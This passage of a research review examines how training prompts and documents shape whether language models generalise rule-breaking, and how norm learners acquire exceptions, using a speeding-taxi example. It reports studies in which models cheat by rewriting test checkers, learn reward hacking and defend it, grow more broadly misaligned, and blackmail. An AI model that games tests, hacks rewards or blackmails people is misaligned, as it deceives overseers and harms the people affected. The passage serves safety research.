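In some cases the permission hardly spreads to other situations. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports on a test that models can pass by rewriting the program that checks their arithmetic. Two models cheated almost every time when the prompt described this loophole, and almost never after the researchers removed the description. However, this compares only the full description with none, so it doesn't show whether a partial description would also lead to cheating. Dubiński and colleagues' models also behaved well until a prompt resembled the training data.

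Stating a permission can also make a model more likely to misbehave when a user asks it to, as inoculation did with two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tries to keep the rule-breaking from spreading by replacing the written permission with a new label that ordinary text can't reproduce. Its models were harder to trigger into reward hacking than those trained with other inoculation methods, but the method failed on two other tasks, involving sycophancy and insulting replies. The label can keep people from triggering the exception by accident, but it doesn't teach the model when the exception is justified.

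### Is the model inferring a norm?

A model that had inferred the norm "write insecure code only when someone needs it for a good reason" would write secure code for everyone else, and it would not insult women in a classroom. The control models sometimes failed the second test, as the 7.1% shows. They also failed the first. Tan and colleagues found that they wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without any stated purpose. Stating a purpose limited the spread of bad behaviour to other subjects, but it did not confine insecure code to requests for it.

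Still, the meaning of the training prompt matters, as it would if the model were inferring a norm. Tan and colleagues compared a prompt saying that the model's code often has a subtle error with a nearly identical one that didn't mention errors. Only the first prevented emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes narrow fine-tuning as eroding a model's safety training, but it also notes that the same insecure code did no such damage when users wanted it for teaching. If the code alone caused the erosion, the stated purpose should have made no difference.

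What a model has already learned can also change what it learns from new examples. Tan and colleagues taught a model that a character called Alice speaks German and one called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice", and Bob still spoke Spanish. When they skipped the first step, the same training made Bob speak German. The model apparently treated the German answers as specific to Alice only if it had already learned which language each character speaks.

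Li, Wichers and colleagues found something similar with values in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). They first trained two models on documents about how each should behave, using a different specification for each model, and then gave both identical fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values, like two newcomers who see the same porter enter the corridor but draw different conclusions because they have read different hospital handbooks.

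Other results fit the analogy badly. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" doesn't justify anything, yet it prevents misalignment at least as well as an innocent explanation would be expected to. An emergency makes a porter's entry acceptable, but this prompt only makes bad behaviour unsurprising. Tan and colleagues explain the effect in terms of surprise. If the prompt already leads the model to produce the behaviour, training has less to change, so it changes the model less in general.

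Emergent misalignment doesn't require a broken rule either. Tan and colleagues also produced it by training models to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the models somehow interpreted these answers as malicious. That may be right, but these answers break no rule, so it is hard to describe the result as the models learning that rules don't matter.

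In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) repeated seven earlier experiments and added irrelevant prompts to the training data, such as a remark about the rotation of Venus. Some of these also reduced the unwanted behaviour in later tests, because the model had learned to show it mainly when the same prompt was present. When they used many rephrasings of an inoculation prompt instead of one fixed sentence, the protection against emergent misalignment from insecure code disappeared. If the protection had come only from the permission the prompt gave, it should have survived rephrasing, so at least part of the effect in that experiment came from the fixed wording. Riché and Warncke could not say how large that part is in general.

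Negation causes similar trouble. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marks bad training examples with a special label and finds that a prompt that negates the label often brings the bad behaviour back. By contrast, a person who knows that the corridor is off limits except in emergencies would stay out if told there was no emergency.

A better description may be that the model learns to expect a kind of behaviour in a kind of context, and that the prompt's meaning helps determine which contexts count as similar. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this. Prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt had produced. Similarity between internal states predicted a prompt's strength better than similarity between the texts did.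 This description would also explain why opposite instructions can both work as triggers, since "adopt an unexpected character" and "never adopt any unexpected characters" are about the same thing.

On this description, thinking in terms of permissions helps with choosing training prompts, because prompts that make sense of the behaviour usually work better than irrelevant ones. It helps less with predicting where the behaviour will return, since a permission shouldn't apply when somebody has just denied it.

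A model's own statements aren't enough to show whether it has learned to treat breaking a rule as a justified exception. Jose and Stastny showed this by trying to teach a model in advance that reward hacking was permitted. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, on the grounds that it helps developers find weaknesses. The model came to defend this view in debates and approve of its own cheating. They then had it practise on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, where it learned to cheat.

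After learning to cheat, the model became more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without reading the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. If it had applied the permission it professed, the cheating should not have made it worse in other ways. Stating in the training prompt that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case" did prevent this wider misalignment in models that hadn't read the documents.

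Documents can affect later learning in other cases. When Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views, models that learned to cheat also took on those views. Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. Jose and Stastny think documents can create a new association but don't easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. A developer who asked their model whether cheating was acceptable would have got a clear and consistent yes, but would have been wrong about how more training on cheating would change it.

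## Asking why the rule was broken

A justified exception can look the same as a mistake however long a learner watches, as with the porters who might only have panicked in emergencies. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, a driverless taxi that speeds in a 50 km/h zone. In one version the road is empty and the taxi is only trying to arrive sooner, and in another the passenger is having a medical emergency, but a speed camera would record the same thing both times.

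Three systems gather evidence that the camera can't record. One asks a teacher about trips that may be hypothetical. Another takes corrections from a judge who gives reasons. Slavkovik and colleagues' own design considers the taxi's account of what it did.

### Choosing the question

In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Rajarshi Roy and Xiaowei Huang built a learner that works out which trip to ask about. It begins with a few traces that a teacher has labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the labels. This list is called the version space. The learner takes one of the shortest formulas as its hypothesis and then repeats three steps:

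1. Pick a rival formula from the version space.
2. Look for a short trace that one of the two formulas accepts and the other rejects. If there is none, the formulas mean the same thing, so drop the rival.
3. Ask the teacher to label the trace, and remove every formula that disagrees with the label. If this removes the hypothesis, the rival takes its place.

Whatever the teacher answers, at least one of the two formulas has to go.

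For the taxi, let *s* mean that it is speeding and *e* that there is an emergency on board. Suppose the teacher has accepted a trip within the limit and rejected one with speeding and no emergency. These four formulas, among others, fit both labels (∨ means "or"):

- G ¬*s*: never speed.
- G (*s* → *e*): speed only during an emergency.
- *e* ∨ G ¬*s*: if the trip starts with an emergency, speed at any point.
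- G (*s* → F *e*): speed if there is an emergency now or later in the trip.

If these were the only candidates, the questions would go as follows.

| Trip the learner asks about | If the rule has no exception | If emergencies are an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding during an emergency | Unacceptable, which leaves only G ¬*s* | Acceptable, which removes G ¬*s* |
| An emergency, then speeding once it is over | Not needed | Unacceptable, which removes *e* ∨ G ¬*s* |
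| Speeding, then an emergency | Not needed | Unacceptable, which removes G (*s* → F *e*) |

One question is enough if there is no exception, but learning an exception takes three, because the learner also has to find out where it begins and ends. For example, a taxi that may speed to get a patient to the hospital is not allowed to speed to its next customer afterwards. A learner that only watched might wait a long time to see a case like that.

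Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 rules with a simulated teacher that always labelled traces correctly. The learner found a rule equivalent to the true one in every run, even with as many as 5.1 million formulas to consider. It needed 16.2 labels on average when it could ask about any sequence of events. In four small simulated worlds, where it could ask only about traces possible there, it needed 12.5. Both figures include ten random traces the teacher labelled at the start.

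None of the 36 rules was a ban with an emergency exception, but the results for other rules give some idea of how many labels one might need. Rules the same length as G ¬*s* needed 10.6 labels, and rules one symbol longer than G (*s* → *e*) needed 15.7.

In the tests, the learner also searched only formulas up to one symbol longer than the true rule, and setting that limit requires knowing roughly how long the rule is. A designer who expected "never speed", which has two symbols, and set the limit at three would have ruled out G (*s* → *e*) before asking anything.

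### Wrong labels and careless hints

The learner never reconsiders a label. If emergencies are an exception and the teacher hastily rejects the first trip in the table, that answer removes all three formulas that mention emergencies, and the learner returns "never speed", which is too strict. If there is no exception and the teacher wrongly accepts the trip, the learned rule will be too loose.

Roy and Huang leave wrong labels and human teachers to future work. As a rough guide, a teacher who mislabels 5% of traces at random has only a 44% chance of labelling 16 in a row correctly. If the learner asked about each trace three times and took the majority answer, that chance would rise to 89%, but the learner might have to ask up to 48 questions. Repeating questions wouldn't help if the teacher had misunderstood the rule.

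A final check on fresh random traces might catch some errors, but probably not a missing exception. In one set of tests, Roy and Huang made the learner compare its hypothesis with only three alternatives in each round, so that it sometimes stopped too early with a wrong rule. Checking with 60 random traces exposed all 44 wrong rules where any sequence of events was allowed, but only 3 of 135 in the simulated worlds. Random behaviour in a realistic world seldom reaches the situations where two rules differ, such as a medical emergency in a speeding taxi.

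The learner can also ask for a hint in ordinary language, with a question such as "Which event should not happen, and when?" Roy and Huang tested wrong hints. When the learner used them only to decide which formulas to compare first, it still found every rule. When it used them to restrict the search, it found the right rule in only 54% to 74% of runs, depending on the test.

In the taxi example, a teacher could easily give a harmful hint. A teacher who thinks of the ordinary case might answer "speeding" and forget about emergencies. The learner would then start with formulas that forbid all speeding. These formulas all agree about emergency trips, so the learner would never ask about one. Unless an earlier label had shown that speeding can be acceptable, the learner would return a rule without the exception. Letting hints restrict the search seems unwise, since correct hints reduced the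 number of questions by at most 16%.

### A judge who gives reasons

The agent in Dargasz (2025), *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, learns from corrections to its own behaviour. It holds default rules that each link a fact to a duty, such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them". It also ranks these rules for cases where they conflict. If the ranking doesn't settle a conflict, the agent chooses at random.

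The agent starts with no rules at all. After each action, a judge can object by naming a duty that the agent neglected and the fact that gave rise to it. The agent then makes three changes:

1. It adds a rule linking the fact to the duty, unless it already has one.
2. It ranks that rule above every rule it was acting on at the time.
3. It adds any rankings that follow. If A outranks B and B outranks C, then A outranks C.

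Suppose a taxi's only rule is to keep to 50 in a 50 zone, and it keeps to 50 while carrying a seriously ill passenger. The judge objects that it should have hurried because of the medical emergency. The taxi now has a rule about emergencies that outranks the speed limit, but the limit still applies when there is no emergency.

Knowing why a rule was broken greatly reduces the evidence needed to learn an exception. After ten trips with one emergency entry, the porters' robot gave the emergency exception a probability of just under 30%, mainly because 50 different circumstances could have explained the entry. A judge who correctly names the emergency as the reason rules out the other 49.

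However, the judge can object only when the agent has neglected a duty, so the taxi can learn that it must hurry in an emergency, but not that it may hurry if it chooses to.

### Rescues and pushes on the bridge

Dargasz tested the agent in a small grid world where it delivers packages across a river. Someone may be crossing the narrow bridge, and the agent can push them into the water by walking into them. Another person walks along the far shore and sometimes falls in. The judge was a program with fixed rules that gave rescuing people priority over not pushing them.

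After 100 episodes with feedback, the agent had learned both duties and the judge's ranking. In 1,000 test episodes, someone ended up in the water in 631, and the agent carried out the rescue every time. The two duties conflicted in 44 episodes, and the agent pushed 44 people off the bridge in total.

A comparison agent, trained with a single reward that combined delivery, rescues and pushes, did better on the same map. It made the rescue in all 874 episodes that needed one and pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It also learned where the person on the shore would fall in, and waited there.

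Dargasz calls this overfitting because the agent was relying on details of one map, including a drowning time that the judge didn't know. That seems right about waiting at the spot where people fall in, but less convincing about the bridge, since a person would also want to know whether there was time to wait.

Further tests show how a ranking that ignores the odds can do harm. Dargasz started every episode with the two duties in conflict and made the outcomes random, with a 50% chance that a collision would push someone in. When a person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent completed 761 rescues in 1,000 episodes and pushed someone in 456 times. When the chance was 30%, it completed 413 rescues and pushed someone in 450 times.

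The judge and the agent also disagreed about what the duties required. The judge wanted the agent to stay off the bridge while anyone was on it, but the agent's training had taught it only to avoid collisions. The judge therefore kept objecting even when the agent had the right rules in the right order, and the agent disregarded these objections. An objection can indicate either a wrong rule or a right rule badly carried out, and this kind of feedback doesn't show which.

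### When the judge is mistaken

The update treats every objection as certainly correct, so a single mistake by the judge can make the taxi's rules too loose. If the judge wrongly names the late hour as the reason for hurrying, the taxi learns to hurry at night and ranks this above the speed limit.

In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) introduced the update and acknowledged that human judges may be inconsistent. They left that problem to future research and planned to start with an automated judge that could not contradict itself. Dargasz used this kind of judge.

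Contradictions would do lasting damage because the update adds rankings but never removes any. Suppose one judge has taught the agent to put rescuing first, and another objects when it pushes someone off the bridge. Each duty now outranks the other. In the agent's logic, a duty doesn't bind if it conflicts with a higher-ranked duty that also applies, so neither binds. If we take the definitions literally, the agent may ignore both people and carry on with its delivery. Further objections can't repair this, because the agent is no longer acting on any duty that a new ranking could override.

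Even a consistent judge could cause a contradiction once the agent has more than two rules. For example, a taxi might be keeping to the speed limit and staying well behind the car ahead when the judge tells it to hurry. The taxi then ranks hurrying above both rules, although hurrying conflicted only with the speed limit. Later the car ahead slows down, the taxi drives too close, and the judge objects. The taxi now ranks keeping its distance above hurrying, which contradicts its earlier ranking. The bridge tests had only two duties, so they could not reveal this problem.

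Ranking a new rule only above the rules it conflicted with would prevent this contradiction. The taxi might still drive too close at first, because it would choose at random between hurrying and keeping its distance, but it would then learn the order from the judge's objection. To cope with inconsistent judges, the agent could also count the judgements for and against each ranking. If a ranking starts at even odds and each judgement has an independent 90% chance of being right, three judgements for it and one against put the odds at 81 to 1 in its favour.

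Counting doesn't settle whose judgements to include. Dargasz suggests involving ethicists and starting the agent with some widely accepted reasons, but doesn't claim to have a complete solution.

### Four kinds of disobedience

Slavkovik and colleagues consider what an institution, such as a traffic authority, should do about a violation. They call intentional violations disobedience, divide them into four kinds, and use four signals to distinguish them from unintentional violations.

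| Violation | Argument offered | Publicity | Sanction | What the violator expects to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | None | Hides it | Tries to avoid it | Nothing |
| Justified exception | Justification | Indifferent | Tries to avoid it | The rule should not apply in this case |
| Civil disobedience | Explanation | Seeks it | Accepts it | The rule |
| Trolling | None | Seeks it | Welcomes it | The sanction |
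| Unintentional violation | Excuse | Indifferent | Tries to avoid it | Nothing |

A justification is a reason not to punish the violator, and an excuse is a reason why the violator couldn't have obeyed. In civil disobedience, the violator's explanation is an argument for changing the rule.

The taxi that speeds on an empty road to save time is a direct violator, and the one with the sick passenger is a justified exception. Slavkovik and colleagues' example of trolling is a car that always exceeds the limit because its owner wants everyone to know they can afford the fines. Their example of civil disobedience is activists who post images of female nipples on a social media platform that bans such images. The activists do this to promote breast self-examination and breastfeeding, and they accept that the platform will ban them too.

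Protest is a problem for learners that count violations. In Oren and Meneguzzi's method and Cranefield and colleagues' path calculation, many public violations would lower the estimated odds that a norm exists, even though the protesters are protesting because they know it exists.

### One taxi through the pipeline

Suppose a camera records the taxi at 80 km/h in the 50 zone. The taxi reports that its passenger had chest pains. The institution handles the event as follows:

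1. **Open a case.** It records the time, the circumstances, the evidence, the taxi's account and the argument the taxi offers.
2. **Look for a violation.** It works out which rules applied and which of them the taxi broke. If a signal is missing or inconsistent, it tries to fill the gap before going on.
3. **Check the justification.** The chest pains must be relevant to the speeding, fit the rest of the taxi's account and not conflict with reliable evidence. The enforcement policy must also allow a waiver for this reason.
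4. **Waive or classify.** If the justification passes, the institution records a violation, classes it as an exception and waives the fine. If not, it chooses among the other categories.
5. **Respond.** It fines direct violators and uses their cases to improve monitoring. It usually treats unintentional violators more leniently and may explain the rule better.

The institution keeps its rules separate from its policy for enforcing them. A waiver is an enforcement decision, so the limit stays at 50 and the taxi's next passenger gets no special treatment. If a taxi firm announced that it was driving at 60 in protest at the limit, and was ready to pay the fines, the institution would fine it and also record the case for the people who review the rules. It would also fine a troll, but would not send that case for review.

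Oddly, this division means that one public protest could lead to a new speed limit, while a thousand taxis with sick passengers would each get a waiver without changing the written rule. The rule would remain too strict, and every taxi would have to argue its case again. Accepted justifications could provide the labelled examples that FOLD or ILASP3 needs to learn an exception, but Slavkovik and colleagues don't propose using them that way.

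The waiver also leaves a violation on the taxi's record, even though the taxi expected the rule not to apply. This is close to the rival view Alcaraz mentions, that a good reason doesn't cancel the violation.

### False and missing reasons

The pipeline is a conceptual design that nobody has tested, so there is no evidence of how often it would put a violation in the wrong category. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a toy version in a narrow domain would have taught them no more about its weaknesses than analysis did. They also assume that the institution makes no mistakes, and they leave appeals to future work.

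The check on justifications looks like the easiest part to exploit, because at a minimum it accepts any relevant and consistent story that no reliable evidence contradicts. Suppose 5% of speeding taxis have a passenger in a medical emergency, and all of them report it. If a fifth of the others invent an emergency, 24% of speeding taxis claim one, and only 21% of the claims are true. Now suppose the institution asks hospitals to check the claims, and they confirm 95% of the true ones and mistakenly confirm 10% of the false ones. About 71% of the confirmed claims are true.

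Agents may have a strong incentive to invent reasons for breaking a rule. Slavkovik and colleagues want agents to consider, before choosing an action, how the institution will classify it and what the sanction will be. An agent that can do this can also work out which argument is most likely to get a fine cancelled. A learner that took its exceptions from unchecked claims would learn that mentioning an emergency makes speeding acceptable, much as a learner that relies on sirens would excuse an ambulance crew that used its siren when there was no emergency.

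Honest violators can also be misclassified. An unconfirmed claim doesn't count, so the case is classed as a direct violation unless it fits another category. In the example, this would happen to one in 20 genuine emergencies. It would also happen to a taxi that sped for a good reason but had no way to report it.

Whether this default is sensible depends on the harms. Under the rule used earlier for the hospital robot, the institution should waive a fine if the probability that the claim is true exceeds *L*/(*L* + *S*), where *L* is the harm of excusing a false claim and *S* the harm of punishing a true one. When only 21% of claims are true, waiving a fine without checking the claim makes sense only if punishing a real emergency is nearly four times as bad as excusing a false one. The difference may not be that large for a small fine, but it could be if the driver would lose a licence.

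Violators can fake or hide the other signals too. A troll who added a plausible complaint about speed limits might get into the record of cases for reform. Someone who broke the limit on principle but told nobody would count as a direct violator.

### Three speeding taxis

Each system would learn something different from three speeding taxis: one with a sick passenger, one in a hurry and one whose owner is protesting against the speed limit. The table applies if the teacher and the judge accept emergencies as an exception and Dargasz's agent was driving.

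| Taxi | Roy and Huang's learner | Dargasz's agent | Slavkovik and colleagues' pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick passenger | Can learn the exception by asking about similar trips | Learns nothing, because the judge has no objection | Waives the fine and keeps the rule |
| In a hurry | Learns that this speeding is unacceptable | Learns to keep to the limit | Fines the taxi |
| Protest | Learns the same as from the taxi in a hurry | Learns the same as from the taxi in a hurry | Fines the taxi and logs a case for reform |

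The agent that learns from a judge finds out that emergencies justify speeding only after it fails to speed in one. A passenger may be harmed as a result, unless the training takes place in a simulation.

A false claim of illness could fool the institution and the judge, who has to decide what the taxi should have done on a real trip. It couldn't fool the teacher, because the learner asks only whether speeding would be acceptable if the passenger were ill.

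An institution could use the same separation when a taxi gives an unfamiliar reason for speeding. It could ask a teacher whether that reason would justify speeding, and ask the hospital whether the passenger was really ill. An invented illness might then prompt a useful question about the rule, but the institution would waive the fine only if the hospital mistakenly confirmed the illness.
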